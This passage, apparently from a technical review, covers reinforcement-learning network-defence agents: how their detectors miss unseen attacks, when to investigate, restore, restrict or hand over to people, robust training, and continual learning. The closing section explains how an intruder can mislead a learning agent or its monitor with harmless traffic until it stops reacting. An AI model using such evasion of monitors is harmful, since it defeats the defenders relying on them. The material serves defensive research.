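| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

All four models detected attacks from many sources, plausibly because their training data still included single-source attacks, which produce similar traffic. The botnet and web rows are based on few connections and vary widely. The FT-Transformer detected 88.2% of botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four.

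Password guessing is the family closest to an authentication breach. The random forest detected 57.3% of it, so the distance between guessing and harmless traffic is at least about 0.56. XGBoost detected only 4.2% from the same 82 numbers, so they contained information it had not learned to use. This failure is different from the one the limit describes, and a better model can fix it.

Zaro also tried two detectors trained only on harmless traffic, which is closer to how a runtime monitor works. With a budget of 1% false alarms, both detected 0.0% of password guessing, although their AUROCs for it were 0.867 and 0.886. The guesses looked stranger than most harmless traffic, but not stranger than 99% of it, which was the threshold for an alarm.

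On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, both tree models detected 100% of the password-guessing attacks withheld from training, while the 1D-CNN detected 7.3%. A detection rate for "unseen attacks" is therefore hard to generalize from one network to another, even for the same model and the same kind of attack.

None of this measures the use of a stolen password, which takes one login rather than many guesses. Zaro also removed addresses and times from the records, which is sensible because a model could otherwise memorise the test network's attackers. But those same details might reveal a misused account.

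### Moving to another network

Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, trained models on one of these two collections and tested them on the other. The attacks came largely from the same tools, but the networks differed. Campos does not report false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate them from the detection rates and balanced accuracies.

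| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 36.7% | 7.1% |
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 68.3% | 10.9% |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 63.3% | 32.1% |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 40.1% | 8.5% |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 29.5% | 20.9% |

The last model flagged attacks only slightly more often than harmless traffic. Part of the problem may be the data, since these are the original collections and the 2017 one has known labelling errors. When Campos withheld whole attack campaigns within it, the best model detected 47.4% of attacks with 2.8% false alarms. On a corrected version, it detected 91.2% with 0.4% false alarms.

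Comparisons between collections can also take information away from the models. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) found a sharp drop in performance between two other collections, but the collections shared only seven measurements. Removing measurements can only reduce the distance between attacks and harmless traffic, so some of the drop would probably have occurred without any change of network.

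*A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) reports much better results, with 99.07% accuracy on unseen attacks and 2.21% false alarms. However, its evaluation labelled a case as a new attack if it lay beyond a chosen distance from known ones. This rewards a system for recognising unusual cases, whether or not they are attacks, and an intruder who behaves like an employee would not get the label. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) similarly criticises detectors that are sold as finding new attacks but often find only unusual behaviour.

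### What identity and device records add

All of these detectors work from network traffic. Identity records instead show which account logged in, when, from which device and place, and with what evidence of identity. MITRE recommends looking for logins at unusual hours, logins from two places too far apart for the time between them, repeated second-factor failures, and people logging in interactively to accounts meant for software. AWS's *Valid Accounts* suggests comparing logins with data from other systems, for example to find a user who has an active session but has not entered the building. Neither page gives detection or false-alarm rates for these checks.

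Suppose 2% of employees' logins and 60% of logins with stolen passwords come from a device the company has not registered. If the two kinds of login otherwise look identical, recording one extra bit, whether the device is registered, raises the distance between them from zero to 0.58. Flagging every unregistered device then catches 60% of the logins with stolen passwords.

It also produces many false alarms. A company with 2,000 logins a day and one stolen-password login every 50 days would get about 40 flags a day, of which roughly 1 in 3,300 would be real. No one would investigate them all by hand, but the company could ask for a second factor on the flagged logins, which most employees can supply and most people who bought a password cannot. MITRE recommends using second factors for all accounts and refusing logins from unapproved devices or from outside known address ranges.

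Some breaches pass these checks too. An attacker who takes over a session creates no new login, so the records help only if they link later requests to a device. If the attacker works through the employee's own computer, the device and location match the employee's. A worker hired under a false identity has a registered laptop and a genuine account. The remaining evidence is what the person does after logging in, such as which files they open, and that may differ little from the work they were hired to do.

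The new records also have to fit into a learned defender's input. The CAGE state describes hosts, while a login belongs to an account that may be used on several hosts. Developers could add the fields and retrain the policy, or run a separate detector on the login records. Either way, training in a simulator would require simulated employees who behave realistically, including travelling, forgetting passwords and buying new phones. If they always logged in at the same time and place, stolen passwords would be easy to catch in the simulator, but on the real network the defender would flag ordinary business trips as attacks.

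## Choosing what the agent does when its training may not apply

Suppose a monitor flags a login from an unregistered device. The agent, or the software around it, has six broad choices, and it can combine some of them.

| Response | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | No interruption if the flag is false | The policy may counter the wrong attack |
| Gather more information | Can separate causes that need different actions | Gives an intruder time, and needs a sensor that shows the difference |
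| Restore a safe state | Removes the intruder's software and returns the agent to familiar states | Interrupts users, erases evidence and leaves stolen passwords valid |
| Restrict the agent's actions | Limits the harm the agent does by mistake | Weakens the defence if the attack is real |
| Hand over to a person | A person may recognise the breach and can take actions the agent lacks | Costs money and time, and reviewers are scarce |
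| Adapt | Can close the gap for later cases | Needs feedback that the attacker cannot control, and usually comes too late for the current attack |

Continuing makes sense when most flags are false alarms and the agent's mistakes are easy to reverse. Otherwise, the choice depends on how likely harm is, how severe it would be, and how much time remains.

### Gathering evidence before a deadline

*Gather or Act?* (Ruzbahani, 2026) studies the choice between investigating and acting in a simulated chemical plant. In one scenario, the readings from a group of sensors stop changing. The cause is either a failed network link, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or a frozen module that digitises the readings, which takes about an hour to replace. Tracing the link takes two minutes and shows which fault occurred.

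Suppose there is a 70% chance that the link is at fault (an invented figure) and a 30% chance that a module is frozen. Repairing the link immediately takes 40 minutes in the first case and 100 in the second, for an average of 58. Tracing the fault first takes 42 minutes in the first case and 62 in the second, for an average of 48. Tracing first saves time on average whenever the chance of a frozen module is above 5%.

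A deadline can reverse this. If the plant will shut itself down in 65 minutes, tracing first prevents the shutdown in both cases, while repairing the link immediately prevents it only 70% of the time. With 41 minutes left, tracing first takes too long in both cases, so the operator should repair the link immediately, though this may not prevent the shutdown.

In general, the value of an investigation $q$ is

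$$\text{VOI}(q) = \min_{a \notin \mathcal{O}} J(a) - J(q),$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of investigations and $J$ is the expected cost of taking an action and then following a fixed rule. The defender should investigate if this value is positive.

Ruzbahani simulated the available actions at 9,908 decision points. When every simulation used the true cause, investigating was the best choice in only about 1% of decisions, because the right repair was nearly always among the options and had already been shown to work. For the decisions in which the defender could not tell the two causes apart, Ruzbahani then averaged the results over both causes, weighted by their probability. Investigating was best in 15.5% of these decisions. In a harder set of incidents, it was best in 33.1% of the ambiguous decisions that offered no backup channel for the readings. Developers will therefore undervalue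 an agent's investigations if they score them using the known true cause.

These incidents were equipment faults. The method assumes that the evidence does not adapt to the defender, and an intruder who forges or suppresses evidence would break that assumption.

### Restoring a safe state

Samaddar and colleagues want their agent to pass unfamiliar situations to experts, but they programmed and tested a different response, restoring the affected host. They ran 1,000 episodes with this step and 1,000 without it, all against the attacker that switches from the Meander strategy to B_line partway through.

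With the restore step, the agent cleaned the host as soon as the monitor flagged the change and switched to its B_line policy at the next step. Unfamiliar transitions then stayed between 0 and 2 per episode. Without the restore step, the agent still changed policy, but the network kept entering states that were missing from the records for B_line, probably because Meander had left behind a combination of compromised hosts that B_line never produces.

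This result measures familiarity, and Samaddar and colleagues do not report whether restoring also improved the score. Each Restore lowers the defender's score by a point. The agent also had a suitable policy to switch to. If the agent does not know the attacker, the flags continue, and restoring a server after each one could repeatedly interrupt that server's users. An intruder who learned to trigger the flags could use the defender for a denial-of-service attack.

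Restoring a host also cannot undo the theft of a password. After an authentication breach, a safe state requires secure accounts as well as secure machines, so someone has to end the intruder's sessions and replace the stolen credentials. The agent in CAGE Challenge 2 has no action for either.

### Restricting the agent's actions

Letting the agent isolate at most two machines per hour without approval would have limited the harm from false alerts in the cyber-range evaluation. It would also slow the defence against a real intruder on ten machines.

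Another kind of restriction is to check each command just before it runs. In Ruzbahani's plant, the software that carries out commands checks whether the evidence for an action is still valid and its preconditions still hold, then reports whether the action was accepted, rejected or completed. A report like this would have shown the supervisor in CAGE Challenge 4 that the simulator was dropping its orders.

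*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a stricter rule for settings where a mistake may be permanent. The agent may act alone only if a mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar state. Otherwise it asks what the mentor would do, does that and records the case, so it can act alone more often as the records grow. It also asks at random in some familiar states and gives less weight to policies that disagree with the mentor. The rule depends on how the agent measures similarity. If a login with a stolen password looks the same as an employee's, the agent will treat it as familiar and act alone.

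### The rule for hand-over

Let $p$ be the chance of harm if the agent continues, $C$ the cost of that harm and $c$ the cost of a review. If a review always prevents the harm, the agent should hand over when

$$p\,C > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{c}{C}.$$

If a review costs 200 and a missed breach costs 50,000 (both invented figures), a review is worthwhile when the chance of a breach is above 0.4%. Flags from a monitor that is right one time in 16 are therefore well worth reviewing. Logins from unregistered devices are not, because only about 1 in 3,300 used a stolen password in the earlier example. Reviewing them all would cost about 660,000 for each breach found, far more than the breach itself.

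If reviews prevent only an average share $v$ of the loss, the condition becomes $p\,v\,C > c$. A reviewer who recognises 80% of breaches but acts in time to prevent only half of the loss from those has $v = 0.4$, which raises the threshold to 1%.

Limited review capacity raises the threshold further. A security company that receives 520 flags a day and spends 20 minutes on each needs about 22 people working eight-hour days. Five people can review only 120 flags a day, and they should choose those with the highest expected loss. If the least likely flag they can review has a 2% chance of being real, the threshold is 2% in practice, and each further review costs the company 1,000 in expected loss from the flag it displaces, rather than 200 in wages.

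Queues build up before reviewers reach full capacity. In the standard model of a queue with one reviewer, flags arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average. If that average is 20 minutes, a flag waits an average of 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time and three hours when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. Attacks make the wait longer because they tend to produce many flags at once. The agent therefore needs a safe default while it waits, such as blocking large transfers from the flagged account.

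Nobody can measure $p$ for an attack that has never occurred in training or on the network. The threshold is still useful because the assessor only has to judge whether $p$ is above or below 0.4%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

### Experiments on asking for help

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should give control to an expert and when to take it back. The agents trained alone, then faced changed versions of 19 tasks, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Each step under the expert's control carried a fixed penalty.

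No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, at a well-chosen frequency, often did about as well as more sophisticated methods. Simple scores based on the policy's confidence in its own action did significantly better than a learned out-of-distribution detector in 10 environments. A developer should therefore check that a monitor does better than random requests before relying on it to decide when to hand over control.

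Danesh and colleagues also had to set the methods' thresholds without access to an expert or the changed tasks. They trained a weaker copy of the agent on only a few tasks and used the finished agent as its expert. In most environments, thresholds chosen this way did almost as well as those chosen on the real test. Developers of a network defender could do the same by training the weaker copy on fewer attacks. But the copy has to be about as weak as the real agent will be after deployment, so developers need a rough idea of how badly the real agent will do. The experts in these experiments were also programs, which, unlike human experts, do not get tired or build up a queue.

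The expert can be a program during deployment too. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) had a small language model suggest an action whenever a learned policy was too uncertain. They tested this on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Asking the language model did not improve performance in familiar settings, but the agent achieved a reward of 0.95 in transfer tasks.

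A later comparison by a team that includes some of the same researchers is less favourable. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), the same method scored 0.89, 0.63 and 0.74 on three versions of the game, while the learned policy on its own scored 0.93, 0.64 and 0.79. The team's new method scored 0.98, 0.93 and 1.00. It has the language model write a whole plan, tests the plan in a hand-written model of the game, and then follows it instead of asking the language model again at every step. If no plan is ready within a time limit, the learned policy takes over again.

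Both parts of this method would be harder for a network defender. It would need a reasonable model of an attack that its developers left out of training. Unlike a frozen lake, the network could also change while the defender waited for a plan, because the attacker could keep moving.

### Training across many environments

Developers can also prepare the agent so that fewer situations call for these responses. In domain randomisation, they vary the simulator's settings from one episode to the next, for example by drawing the false-alarm rate from anywhere between 1% and 20%. The agent learns the policy with the highest average reward,

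$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim D}\,[J_M(\pi)],$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the developers draw each environment $M$, and $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in that environment. CAGE Challenge 4 does this with network layouts.

Some differences need no randomisation because the policy's design can handle them. The graph-based policies of King and colleagues ignore the order of the machines. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman, 2025) adds components to existing agents so that they can defend networks of a different layout or size without retraining.

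A good average can hide a bad result in a rare environment. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning instead maximises the reward in the worst environment of a chosen set $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; J_M(\pi).$$

The two-machine office shows the difference. The agent is in one of two offices but cannot tell which. Innocent activity sets off the laptop's alert 5% of the time in one office and 20% of the time in the other. The table gives the average reward after an alert.

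| Choice after an alert | Office with 5% false alarms | Office with 20% false alarms | Worst case | Average if 90% of alerts come from the second office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the laptop | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Wait | −1.56 | −0.70 | −1.56 | −0.79 |

With domain randomisation in these proportions, the agent learns to wait, whereas with robust training it learns to restore. Robust training limits the loss to 1 point in either office, but lowers ordinary performance by an average of 0.21 points per alert. An agent with memory could do better than both by estimating the false-alarm rate as it runs, as the epistemic POMDP suggests.

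### Choosing the set of environments

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to build the set. Developers start with the simulator's transition probabilities and include every alternative within a distance $\sigma$ of them, separately for each state and action. If the distance is the share of probability that moves to other outcomes and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the attacker's 30% chance of reaching the server could be anything from 20% to 40%, and the robust policy is optimized for 40%. Because it is optimized for the worst value in every state at once, the policy may be more cautious than any real network requires.

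Learning a robust policy can take fewer samples than learning an ordinary one. With this distance, a discount of 0.99 and $\sigma = 0.1$, Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that it takes about a tenth as many, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. One reason is that the worst-case values differ less from state to state. With another common measure, the chi-squared divergence, and the same $\sigma$, the formulas imply that robust learning takes at least ten times as many samples as ordinary learning.

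The distance also determines which differences from the simulator the set includes. The first distance allows transitions that never happen in the simulator. The chi-squared divergence does not, because it becomes infinite if such a transition has any probability. Neither allows states that the simulator lacks.

The guarantee holds only if the set contains the true environment. Suppose the intruder has an employee's password and logs back in as soon as the agent has restored the laptop, which happens in neither office in the set. Restoring after a genuine alert then yields −3 (−1 for the restore and −2 for the laptop), which is below the guaranteed worst case of −1. The training samples all come from the original simulator, so collecting more of them cannot be used to check whether $\sigma$ is large enough. Setting $\sigma$ very high doesn't solve the problem either, because at $\sigma =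 0.7$ the agent would prepare for an attacker who always reaches the server.

### The case for learning after deployment

Behdin and colleagues object that domain randomisation and similar methods still assume that developers can close the gap during training. They argue for learning after deployment instead, and give two commercial examples.

Cursor Tab, a system that suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers update it every 1.5 to 2 hours using data on which suggestions people accept. It later showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021 the ride-sharing company Lyft deployed a system that keeps learning how to match drivers with passengers, and the system brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. These figures show that learning from live feedback can improve results, but they do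 not separate the benefit of constant updates from the benefit of using real feedback at all.

One objection to agents that keep learning after deployment is that they may change into something testers never examined, whereas a fixed policy can be tested thoroughly beforehand. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as its surroundings change. They recommend continuous checks and a fallback policy that operators can activate if the learner misbehaves. Before launching its new system worldwide, Lyft repeatedly alternated between it and the old one to measure the difference.

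Their argument covers only deployments with a trustworthy reward signal, which a network defender mostly lacks.

### Slow recovery after a change

Learning agents can also take a long time to notice that the world has changed. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, simulated agents that estimate how often the evidence supports each of 100 claims. The true rate was 80% for the first 500 steps and then dropped to 20%. Each agent multiplied the weight of its old evidence by a factor $\gamma$ at every update, which gives it an effective memory of $1/(1-\gamma)$ observations. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the discount on rewards.)

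The agent with a memory of 1,000 observations was the most accurate before the change but recovered much more slowly than the noisier agent with a memory of 20. Once an agent's memory is full, its average estimate $n$ observations after the change is $0.2 + 0.6\gamma^n$. That estimate falls below 50% after 14 observations for the short memory and 693 for the long one.

Chong and colleagues also report that the long-memory agent recovered more slowly than one that never forgets. Their update rule implies the opposite if both agents start with no evidence, because after 500 observations the long-memory agent retains evidence equivalent to only about 394.

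In another simulation, an agent that checked the claims it was least sure about learned faster than one that checked at random, but did worse just after the change because it had become confident in the old answers. Chong and colleagues suggest that an agent should discard its old evidence when an observation surprises it enough, but did not test this.

Planning avoids some of the delay. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) describes a defender that searches for a good action at every step instead of learning a policy in advance. With less than 15 seconds of search, it performed as well as methods that train for hours. According to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, the defender also adapts to changes in the network's layout. However, the search relies on a model that the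 researchers built from the simulator's source code, and a real network has no such code.

In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024), the defender's model may be wrong, and the defender updates it by Bayesian learning during operation. If every model the defender considers is wrong, this learning can at best settle on the one that fits the observations most closely.

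### Attackers who shape what the agent learns

An attacker can influence an agent that learns from the attacker's behaviour. Suppose an agent uses the same forgetting rule and estimates that 80% of night-time bursts of traffic are attacks. An intruder can lower that estimate by sending harmless bursts until the agent stops reacting. If the agent has a memory of 20 observations, ten bursts bring the estimate below 50%, while a memory of 1,000 requires 470. A short memory therefore helps an agent recover from a real change but also makes the agent easier to mislead.

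A monitor that keeps learning has the same weakness. Samaddar and colleagues' transition table accepts any transition that appears in its records. If it added new transitions automatically during operation, an intruder who went unnoticed once could repeat the same steps without being flagged. They leave online learning to future work.

Developers can reduce the risk by letting the agent and its monitor learn only from cases that a person has checked, and by testing each updated version on attacks withheld from training before it replaces the old one. The agent can then learn only as fast as the reviewers work, and it will still learn incorrectly from any breach they mistake for normal use.
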